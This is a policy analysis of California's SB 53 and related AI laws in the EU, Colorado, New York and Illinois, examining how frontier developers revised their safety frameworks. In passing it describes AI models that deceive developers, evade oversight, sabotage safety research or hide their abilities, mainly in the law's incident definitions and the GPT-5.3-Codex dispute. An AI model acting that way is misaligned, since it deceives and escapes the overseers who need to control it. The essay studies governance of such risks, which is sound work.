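Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its duties became both binding and enforceable on 1 January 2026. Developers therefore had 94 days to comply early with the final law.

### What SB 53 requires, and of whom

SB 53 was California's second attempt at such a law. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as a much narrower, "very light-touch" bill based on the experts' recommendations.

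Some duties apply to every "frontier developer", meaning any company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the law's computing threshold. That threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

| Duty | Who has it | When | Who sees the result |
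|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | From 1 January 2026, with a review at least once a year | The public |
| Transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers | By the day of release | The public |
| Summary of risks from internal use of models | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | California's Office of Emergency Services |
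| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| Warning of imminent danger to life | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| Anonymous channel for staff concerns | Large developers | Permanently, with monthly updates to the employee | The company |

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the protection of unreleased model weights. SB 53 sets no standard for any of them. According to the committee analysis, developers must explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks, so a company with minimal safety practices can probably comply by describing them accurately.

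The transparency report covers basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments and describe how much outsiders were involved. Companies can put all this in the system cards that many of them already published, so the requirement added little work.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

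The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that reveals a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed in the summer of 2026 caused no reported deaths or injuries, so California could expect reports of them only if they counted as such deception.

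SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers or breaches of the law, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed an earlier draft's protections for contractors. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The attorney general can seek that amount for each violation, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, one maximum penalty is 0.2 percent of revenue, compared with up to 3 percent under the AI Act.

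### The incentive to promise little

Because SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, a precise promise becomes a legal risk. A company that commits to outside testing before every release breaks the law if it skips one test, while a company that says it "may" use outside testers can skip tests legally. Before 2026, either company would have faced only criticism for skipping a test.

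Developers can also strengthen or weaken their frameworks at any time without anyone's approval. After a material change, a company has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, and the law sets no standard for the justification. A company could apparently weaken a safeguard, release a model under the revised framework and publish the revision a few weeks later. It would still have to summarise what it had done under the framework in a transparency report on the day of release.

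Developers can also limit the risk by keeping ambitious promises out of the document that the law covers. Anthropic keeps its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its Frontier Compliance Framework, which SB 53 covers. When it published the framework in December 2025, it argued that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later", but that is true only of commitments in the framework. Two months later Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which was in the voluntary policy. It explained the decision at length, though SB 53 does not seem to have required it to.

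SB 53 can still apply to a voluntary policy, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and that ban extends beyond the framework. A company that claimed to follow a voluntary policy while ignoring it could be in breach. Companies also have reasons to promise more, since publicly weakening a commitment is embarrassing and those that have signed the EU code's safety chapter must give the AI Office specific risk limits whatever they publish in California.

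### Who had published what by 1 January 2026

Companies could build on existing templates and frameworks. METR revised its template for a safety framework in November 2025 to draw on SB 53, adding a section on reports about the internal use of models (METR, 2025). Most of the large developers also had their own frameworks, which were among the twelve on METR's list.

| Company | Policy in place on 1 January 2026 | Date of that version | Next major document |
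|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 | – |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 December 2025 | Rewritten, 30 June 2026 |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Version 3.1, 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, 28 May 2026 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | By March 2025 | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, 8 April 2026 |
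| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | By March 2025 | None visible |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | By March 2025 | None visible |

Of these seven companies, only Anthropic and xAI are known to have published a document for SB 53 before the law took effect. Anthropic published its document thirteen days ahead and xAI two days ahead. Such late dates fit the decision rule for early compliance.

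The other five were not necessarily late. SB 53 doesn't require a new document, or one that mentions the law, so an older policy is enough if it covers the ten topics and the company follows it. It is harder to determine whether the older policies covered those topics.

Google had the best claim to be ready. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) came out a week before Newsom signed SB 53. The bill had last been amended only 17 days before the framework's release, so Google is very unlikely to have written it from the final text, although drafts of the bill had been public since January. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, has not introduced a separate compliance framework. If its single policy is also its SB 53 framework, all its commitments are enforceable in California, which should make Google especially cautious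 about adding more. Yet Google raised its security standard in version 3.1 to deal with threats from insiders, well-resourced criminals and other non-state groups, so the incentive to promise little is not always decisive.

Meta's position was weaker because its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* added loss of control to its risk areas only in April 2026, three months after SB 53 had made it one of the law's concerns. The delay mattered legally only if Meta had by then started training a model above the law's computing threshold. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new version "more rigorous" and announced it alongside a safety report on its Muse Spark model. SB 53 also requires a transparency report by the time a model is released, so the timing doesn't distinguish the law's influence from that of the product launch.

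OpenAI did not publish the document it now names as its SB 53 framework until almost five months after the law began requiring one. Before then, it seems to have relied on its voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, which defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53's threshold is 50 people or $1 billion. OpenAI noted that its safeguards also addressed many smaller harms, but it had not designed the policy around the risks that the law defines.

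Neither Microsoft nor Amazon seems to have published anything specifically for SB 53. They may have relied on their existing policies, or may not have trained a model large enough for the law to apply.

### How xAI rewrote its policy, twice

xAI offers the clearest comparison, because it had published a policy a month before SB 53 was law, replaced it two days before the duties applied, and replaced it again six months later. The table compares xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) with xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) and its successor (2026).

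| Subject | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of catastrophe | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | SB 53's definition | No figures |
| Limits for releasing a model | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions; dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a test | The same | No figures |
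| Internal use | Measure how much of xAI's code its models write | Also review risks such as evading oversight "before extensive rollout" | Assess risks throughout a model's life |
| Incidents | Possible responses to an imminent threat | Also names ways to detect incidents | Also promises reports to authorities by legal deadlines |
| Staff concerns | xAI "will allow" anonymous reports | xAI "allow[s]" them | General mention of "employee escalation" |
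| Security | "Appropriate" standards | Names encryption, access controls and monitoring | Adds a security goal, reviewed every year |

SB 53 almost certainly caused most of xAI's additions in December. xAI copied the law's definition of catastrophic risk into a footnote and added a paragraph on the national and industry standards it consults, which is the first of the law's ten topics. Its new sentence on internal use mentions extensive use and the evasion of oversight, both on the law's list. The change from "will allow" to "allow" is also consistent with this explanation, since an anonymous channel became compulsory on 1 January. xAI also attached a disclosure about training data for another California law, AB 2013.

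The additions committed xAI to little, however. The one sentence about internal use doesn't specify what tests xAI runs or who can stop a rollout. Most of the August text reappeared unchanged, including both numerical limits and the promise that more would follow. The second limit allows xAI to release a model that gives dishonest answers almost half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the August version, had objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk from misaligned AI. SB 53 sets no standard for thresholds, so xAI could keep the MASK limit.

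In June 2026 xAI removed both limits, along with the 50-death definition and the reference to California's law. It now refers to thresholds and risk tiers without stating any. It promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. This promise sounds stricter than before but would be hard to break, because it depends on limits that xAI sets itself and doesn't disclose.

A company that wanted to reduce its exposure under SB 53 would do this, but xAI may instead have been responding to the EU code, whose safety chapter it had signed. It wrote the June version largely in the code's vocabulary and dated it a month before the AI Office gained its powers. It also added harmful manipulation, a risk that the code requires signatories to assess. The AI Office may have a fuller version with numerical limits, since the code requires companies to publish only a summary. xAI had also removed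 specific thresholds from an earlier draft in 2025, before SB 53 became law.

Some of xAI's changes were probably a response to its models' growing abilities. In December, it reported that its models were worse at hacking than a human professional, and it relied on training them to refuse clearly criminal requests. By June, it accepted that frontier models could meaningfully help attackers and added filters and monitoring for cyberattacks, though no change in California law had prompted this.

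### What OpenAI added to its voluntary policy

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI (2026) says it keeps practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework.

The new framework covers risks at SB 53's lower level of harm. It includes procedures for detecting, investigating and reporting incidents, and names the American subsidiary responsible for complying with California's law. OpenAI also commits to assessing the framework every 12 months and publishing its reasons for any material change within 30 days. Both intervals come from the statute. The risk process covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. That wording is also close to the law's, and it lets OpenAI decide which cases count.

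Much of the rest restates existing policy. OpenAI's tiers for biological and cyber risks largely follow the capability levels in the Preparedness Framework, and the same internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. The new category of harmful manipulation comes from the EU code, and OpenAI has not yet set tiers for it.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish standalone whistleblowing policies. Anthropic was preparing to release its policy in late 2025, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, so SB 53 may have prompted it. If so, Anthropic went further than the law, which requires an internal reporting channel but not a public policy. AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing in AI, welcomes publication but points out that publishing a policy is not the same as acting on it. It wants companies to track how many reports they receive, how often staff choose to stay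 anonymous, and how often someone retaliates.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first that the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, OpenAI did so as a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

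The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own policy and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the policy required special safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have implemented these safeguards before release.

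OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards were needed only for a model that combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown no such ability. OpenAI conceded that the policy's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the system card. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect measures and expert judgment.

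The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led international benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, thought the wording wasn't ambiguous.

The legal result could depend on which part of SB 53 the attorney general used. The ban on misleading statements excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The committee analysis lists no such excuse for breaking the duty to follow the framework. OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would help against a charge of misleading the public, but it might not help against a charge of breaking the framework if a court read the policy as the Midas Project does. If the system card changed the policy, OpenAI may also have had to publish a revised framework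 and a justification within 30 days.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty under SB 53 over this release has become public, but the Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in.

Whoever is right, the dispute shows that OpenAI made little use of the three months before SB 53 applied. It apparently left in place a sentence that it later called ambiguous, even though that sentence was about to become enforceable. In the new framework of May 2026, which has no equivalent rule, OpenAI promises to match its safeguards to a model's capabilities and not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. A similar complaint would now be harder to make, unless a court treated the Preparedness Framework as part of what SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. OpenAI leaves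 some room for that argument by saying the two documents together describe its practices.

More evidence should arrive in January 2027, when California's Office of Emergency Services is due to release its first annual report on safety incidents and the attorney general is due to release one on whistleblowers. Both reports will contain anonymized, aggregated information, so readers may learn how many incidents developers reported but not which developers reported them.

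### New York's 72 hours

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will impose mostly the same duties on large developers as California's law. Its main addition is a shorter deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, 72 hours instead of 15 days. The Paypers, a financial technology news site, reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for large developers and that a first violation can cost up to $1 million.

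To meet the 72-hour limit, a company needs to have a process ready for noticing an incident, working out what happened and getting a legal opinion on whether the law covers it. A company that has signed the EU code's safety chapter should already have such a process, because the code's shortest deadline is shorter than 72 hours.

Published frameworks show almost no preparation specific to New York. OpenAI named California's law and the EU code in its May 2026 framework but not the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul had signed five months earlier. It promised to send incident reports "within the required deadlines", and xAI used nearly the same phrase in June. That wording lets a company meet a new deadline without rewriting its framework. Anthropic similarly planned for later laws by making its compliance framework, published the day Hochul signed the RAISE Act, cover other regulatory requirements.

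Companies may have done more internally, such as training staff or rehearsing an incident report. But RAISE will be a poor test of anticipatory compliance because California already requires most of the same things. The best evidence would be companies' registration dates, or a first incident report in January that met the deadline.

### Illinois's audits

Illinois's SB 315 is more demanding, because from 2028 it adds the yearly independent audits that California's legislators dropped from SB 53.

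OpenAI supported Illinois's SB 315 before it passed. In June 2026, it published *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI*, which proposes a federal framework based on the emerging consensus in state laws. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security + Technology's close reading of the proposal, lists SB 315, SB 53 and RAISE among the laws the framework would write into federal law. Nine days after Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July, Lehane (2026) welcomed the three laws on OpenAI's behalf as progress towards a common baseline in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

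Support for an audit law is stronger evidence of willingness to accept new requirements than support for SB 53, which mostly required what OpenAI already did. But a company gives up little by endorsing a duty that begins eighteen months later and that Congress might replace first.

No large developer is publicly known to have hired an auditor for SB 315. OpenAI and xAI have a partial start, since both cite SOC 2 assessments, in which outside auditors examine a company's information security. Those auditors don't judge whether a company properly tested whether a model could help with biological weapons. Few firms have experience judging such tests, so a developer that waits until late 2027 may struggle to find an auditor. This is a reason to begin early, even at some cost.

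The audits could also give companies more reason to promise little. An auditor who measures a company against its own framework will find fewer failures if the framework makes fewer specific promises, and companies have until the end of 2027 to revise theirs. Removing numbers and firm commitments in the months before the first audits would weaken the law. Companies could instead add commitments precise enough for an auditor to check, in which case the Illinois law would have changed their conduct before its audit requirement applied to them.

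## Duties that were postponed in the EU and Colorado

California's duties applied on the date its legislature had set, but the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and Colorado's AI Act did not take effect as scheduled. Companies that had prepared on time for the EU's rules learned days before the deadline that they had at least another year. Colorado's legislature repealed its law after companies had prepared for it. These rules mainly affect businesses that sell or use AI for decisions about people, rather than developers of frontier models, but they are the best available test of what happens to early compliance when a deadline changes.

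### The AI Act's high-risk duties

An AI system is high-risk under the AI Act if it performs a safety function in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if it is intended for a use that the Act lists as sensitive. Examples of these uses are employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026). The provider must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works, make it robust and allow for human oversight. The provider must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the requirements and sometimes involves an outside body. A business that uses the system, such as an employer screening job applicants, must oversee it, keep records and inform its workers.

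The duties for the listed uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and the final law moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. According to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. For eight months, the legal deadline was therefore still August 2026, but companies had good reason to expect a later one.

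The Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. Harmonised standards turn the Act's general requirements into procedures that engineers can follow, and systems that meet them are presumed to comply. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards in May 2023. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Several member states had not yet appointed enforcement authorities. The Commission also missed its own deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, as Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* (2026) reported. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, state that these delays risked a significant increase in costs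 if the original date were kept.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) estimated that its amendments together could save about €297 million to €433 million. The Commission carried out no impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and left no alternatives worth comparing.

The Commission first wanted the duties to apply a set time after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with a final date in case they never were. The EU's data protection authorities questioned whether this would undermine legal certainty, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB, EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. The final law has fixed dates instead.

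The authorities also worried about people's fundamental rights during the delay. Agustín Reyna of BEUC, a European consumer organisation, called the proposal deregulation "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech" in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). Another objection was that a later date exempts more systems, because those already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, warning that a hiring system launched before December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely".

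In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the delay would not solve the problem, because the Act's difficulties lie mostly in its design. For example, the same standards have to suit health care, education and law enforcement. A provider that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it at the end of 2027. By October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

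The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates, although they had no harmonised standards either. The Commission had not requested any by October 2026. Unlike providers of high-risk systems, providers of these models had a detailed code of practice that the Commission could point them to, but it did not carry the same legal presumption as harmonised standards.

### The AI Pact

While the standards were late, the Commission encouraged companies to comply early through its AI Pact. Anyone can join the Pact's network, and companies can also sign voluntary pledges. In December 2025 the network had 3,265 members, and more than 230 companies had signed pledges, according to the European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025). Membership is weak evidence of preparation, because it mostly gives access to webinars and discussions.

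Pledgers' core commitments are to adopt a strategy for governing AI and working towards compliance, map which of their systems are likely to be high-risk, and promote AI literacy among staff. More than half also pledged other measures, such as human oversight or labels on AI-generated content. The European Commission's list of pledgers includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

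By December 2025 the AI Office had received 105 progress reports, from fewer than half of the pledgers, because companies report a year after joining. Companies reported the most progress on AI literacy, through awareness campaigns, training courses and guidelines for everyday use. They often adapted their GDPR procedures. Many did more than they had promised or brought their timetables forward, often after hearing what other members were doing. This is some evidence that companies coordinate on a published standard, as Richard McAdams's theory suggests.

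The reports have serious limits as evidence. Companies described their own progress on pledges that were not legally binding, and the Commission does not claim to have verified what they wrote. Its statement that all pledgers had "initiated internal processes" describes a minimal step, and it covers companies that had not yet reported. Companies that volunteer for such a programme may also be those that would have prepared anyway.

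AI literacy is a poor test of anticipatory compliance because the Act had required it since February 2025, although enforcement began only in August 2026. Mapping high-risk systems is a better test, because the duties for those systems did not yet apply. But neither the European Commission's article nor its fact page, *AI Pact pledgers' achievements*, gives the number of systems that companies found or changed. Some companies published their own accounts. Atlassian, a software company, reported on five pledges and said it wanted to be a step ahead of its customers' needs, which suggests that fear of a regulator was not its only motive.

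Pledgers also told the AI Office what compliance was costing them and asked for timely standards and guidance. The Commission says this feedback contributed to the Omnibus, so a programme for early compliance helped make the case for postponement. Companies that had tried to comply were well placed to discover what was missing, and their complaints may have been more informative than those of companies that had done nothing. The pledgers also stood to save money if the Commission relaxed the rules.

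The Omnibus moved the high-risk dates and also relaxed the literacy duty. Companies previously had to ensure sufficient AI literacy among their staff. They now have to take measures to support its development, but do not have to guarantee any particular level. A pledger that had trained its whole workforce to a set standard had done more than the amended law requires.

### What companies did once a delay seemed likely

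The decision rule for early compliance predicts that many companies would stop preparing when they heard about the proposed delay. Testing this would require surveying the same companies about their budgets and plans before and after November 2025, and no such survey is publicly known. The existing surveys mostly measure how prepared companies felt, and several come from firms that sell legal or compliance services.

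Littler, an employment law firm, surveyed more than 400 human resources executives, business leaders and in-house lawyers across Europe in autumn 2025. Only 18 percent said their organisations were very prepared to comply with the AI Act, though the original deadline was less than a year away. Another 20 percent said they were not at all prepared, the same share as in 2024. Many companies may therefore have had no advanced compliance programme to abandon when the Commission proposed the delay.

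Ethisphere (2026), a company that sells compliance services, surveyed 134 organisations, most of them large and multinational, in June and July 2026, when the delay was close to becoming law. In their own ethics and compliance work, 85 percent had a written policy on AI, but only 32 percent monitored or audited the use of AI tools, and 15 percent required staff to document AI-assisted work.

Only 2 percent of respondents named regulatory uncertainty as the main obstacle to responsible AI adoption. Ethisphere concludes that compliance departments were not waiting for the EU. But a company could adopt AI while postponing its preparations for the AI Act, so the answer is weak evidence about the effect of the delay.

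Statements from German industry explain why some companies might have waited even without a delay. Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, found that 93 percent of companies affected by the AI Act considered the effort of implementing it fairly or very high. In a statement to the German parliament in March 2026, Kilian (2026) described considerable uncertainty among European technology companies about how to apply the rules. Parliament was then less than five months from the original deadline and still considering the bill that would organise supervision under the Act in Germany.

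Ralf Wintergerst, president of the industry association Bitkom, said just before August 2026 that companies had effectively had no time to prepare for the Act's transparency rules, despite the two-year transition, because essential guidance had only recently appeared. He welcomed the extra time for high-risk systems. Bitkom has an interest in emphasising the law's burden, but the missed deadlines for standards and guidance support his complaint.

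Some companies had reasons to keep preparing despite the delay. Abhishek Sharma, in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not*, argues that many AI suppliers outside the EU will have to answer customers' questions about the Act before they hear from a regulator. He runs a business in the field, so he has an interest in companies continuing to prepare. Law firms gave similar advice. Komsitsky, Whinder and Hill Smith (2026), in *Workplace AI*, told employers to use the delay for groundwork. Neither article measures how many companies kept preparing.

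The Omnibus removed one obstacle to preparing early. Checking a system for bias can require sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, which privacy law restricts. The amended Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data under strict safeguards before the duties apply. According to the recitals, the purpose is to help providers prepare to comply.

### Colorado's AI Act

In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed SB 24-205, the first broad state AI law in the United States. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in how AI-assisted decisions treat people in areas such as jobs, housing and health care. Businesses using the systems also had to run risk management programmes and carry out annual impact assessments.

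| Date | Change to the law | Duties due to apply |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signs SB 24-205 | 1 February 2026 |
| 28 August 2025 | Polis signs a postponement | 30 June 2026 |
| 14 May 2026 | Polis signs SB 26-189, which repeals and replaces the first law | 1 January 2027 |

Companies had reason to doubt the law's original effective date from the start. Polis signed the law "with reservations" and asked the legislature to revisit it before it took effect, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Legislators failed to agree on changes in their regular 2025 session. They failed again in a special session that August and postponed the date instead, HR Dive (2025) reported.

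Polis then set up a working group in October 2025. The legislature adopted the group's mid-March 2026 proposal almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). In April, before the new bill passed, xAI challenged the old law in federal court, the US Justice Department joined the case, and the court stayed enforcement. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, confirmed that he would not enforce the old law that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026), and none of its duties ever applied.

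Colorado's replacement for its AI Act drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. It still requires disclosure and record-keeping when AI is used for important decisions, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

Preparing for the new date has also been difficult. Weiser published draft rules on 11 August 2026 and scheduled a hearing for 26 October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), just over nine weeks before the duties were due to apply. Business groups asked him to reconsider the rules, partly because of the tight timetable, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. In June, LawFuel had advised companies to assume that the January date would hold, but noted that enforcement depended on rules that did not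 yet exist.

There is little evidence of how many companies had prepared for the old law. Illinois Lawyer Now's *The Colorado AI Act Everyone Was Preparing For No Longer Exists* (2026) told businesses getting ready for June that they "were preparing for the wrong thing", but it gave no figures. In a survey of American employers, Littler (2026) found that 68 percent had a formal policy on the use of AI at work, compared with 38 percent who reported a specific policy in 2025. The questions differed, so part of the rise may come from the wording. Employers had many reasons besides Colorado's law to write a policy, and the state's repeated delays evidently did not stop them.

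How much work a company lost to the repeal depended on how it had prepared. An employer that had listed the AI tools it used in hiring and drafted notices for applicants can probably reuse that work under the new law. Colorado no longer requires impact assessments or a full risk management programme, so the companies that prepared most thoroughly probably lost the most work, unless they found the assessments useful in themselves.

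### Federal attempts to override state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law can override, or "pre-empt", state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In an executive order on 11 December 2025, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. The order could not repeal a state law by itself, so developers' duties remained unless a court or Congress acted.

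The Justice Department's intervention in Colorado was the order's most visible result. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the administration's pre-emption efforts and the EU's delay among the concerns that led to Colorado's rewrite, but much of the chronology contradicts this. Governor Polis set up his working group two months before the order, and the group published its proposal before xAI sued and before EU negotiators agreed on their delay in May 2026. Federal pressure may have helped the bill pass, but Polis had wanted changes since 2024.

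The Trump administration continued to campaign against state AI laws after Colorado had changed its own. According to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, a proposal it published in July 2026 specifically mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. The federal government had still not pre-empted the frontier AI laws of California, New York or Illinois.

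The order does not seem to have stopped frontier developers from preparing for California's SB 53. Anthropic and xAI both published their compliance frameworks within three weeks of the order. Both had probably done most of the work already, and neither could count on a court to suspend the law before 1 January. Abandoning an almost finished document would have saved little money and risked a penalty.

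xAI's conduct suggests that the content of a law mattered more than the chance of federal help. Within four months it published a framework for California and sued to block Colorado's law. SB 53 let xAI describe safety practices of its own choosing, while Colorado would have held it to a standard of reasonable care in how its systems affected people. Pre-emption may have more influence on expensive duties that are still distant, such as the audits Illinois will require from 2028, because Congress has time to act before companies must pay for them.

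### Who pays when a date moves

A delay is hardest on companies that believed the original date, because they have already paid for staff, consultants and documentation that competitors put off. At the net running cost of €50,000 a month from the earlier illustration, a company that kept its programme going through the EU's sixteen-month delay would spend €800,000 that a competitor could avoid by waiting. It could suspend the programme instead, but it would lose trained staff and have to restart later. Repeated delays also make companies less likely to believe the next date. A Colorado business that prepared for both February and June 2026 has good reason to wait for final rules before preparing again.

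Keeping an unworkable date also wastes money, even for companies that prepared carefully. Without harmonised standards, a provider has to devise its own way of meeting the requirements, and may have to redo the work when the standards appear. Companies that prepared early for the GDPR ran the same risk. Uncertainty is also harder on small companies because, as Raposo points out, it favours companies with enough lawyers, money and time to deal with it.

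The EU had a good reason to move the date, since most of the standards did not exist, but it acted late. CEN and CENELEC had missed their second deadline by the end of August 2025, almost a year before the duties were to apply. An earlier decision would have spared companies months of preparation for a date that few expected to hold. Job applicants and borrowers would still have had to wait longer for the Act's protection.

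The Commission's movable date would have guaranteed companies some time to work with finished standards, provided the standards arrived before the final cut-off. But companies could not have known exactly when to have staff and budget ready. The fixed dates solve that problem, but companies again depend on the standards bodies to finish in time. According to the recitals, the Commission should also have its supporting measures ready in time, which for the listed uses means well before December 2027.

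## Early responses that avoid a rule

A company can use the time before a law binds it to avoid ever having to comply, rather than just waiting for the legislature to postpone the date. It can keep a product out of the jurisdiction, arrange its affairs to fall outside the rule, or persuade legislators to change the rule. Banks did the last two before Basel III. None of these responses is early compliance, although some still give the public the protection that legislators wanted.

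### Products that companies withhold or delay

In July 2024 Meta decided to withhold its next multimodal model, and later ones, from customers in the EU. Multimodal models work with images, audio and video as well as text. Meta blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Axios reported the decision in *Scoop* (2024), five days after the EU published the AI Act. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) describes the decision as a response to uncertainty in a policy environment shaped by the Act.

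Axios reported, however, that Meta's problem was with the GDPR. Meta had announced in May that it would train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, and had sent EU users more than two billion notices about opting out. In June it had to pause training on EU data, and privacy regulators then sent it dozens of questions. Britain has a nearly identical privacy law, yet Meta planned to release the model there because it expected less uncertainty from British regulators. So the wording of the law can't have been the whole reason.

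Meta carried out the decision through its licences. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the terms for Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 deny the multimodal models to companies based in the EU and to individuals who live there. A company based elsewhere may build a product on the models, including with developers in its EU office, and sell it to Europeans. European consumers can therefore still use the models, but only through products from companies based outside the EU, so the restriction would protect very few people if the models were dangerous to their users.

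| Product | What the company did | Law blamed | Did it reach the EU later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's multimodal Llama models | Withheld the licence from EU companies and residents | GDPR | No, but Meta released a comparable model in August 2026 |
| Meta's AI assistant | Launched late | Privacy law | Yes, in 2025, with fewer features |
| Apple Intelligence | Delayed it in 2024 | Digital Markets Act | Yes, on iPhones in spring 2025 |
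| Apple's Siri AI | Left it out of the 2026 iPhone and iPad software | Digital Markets Act | Apple gave no date in June 2026 |
| Meta's Muse agent | Launched three months after the United States | None | Yes, in December 2026 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 | Retired both models | AI Act, in part | Not applicable |

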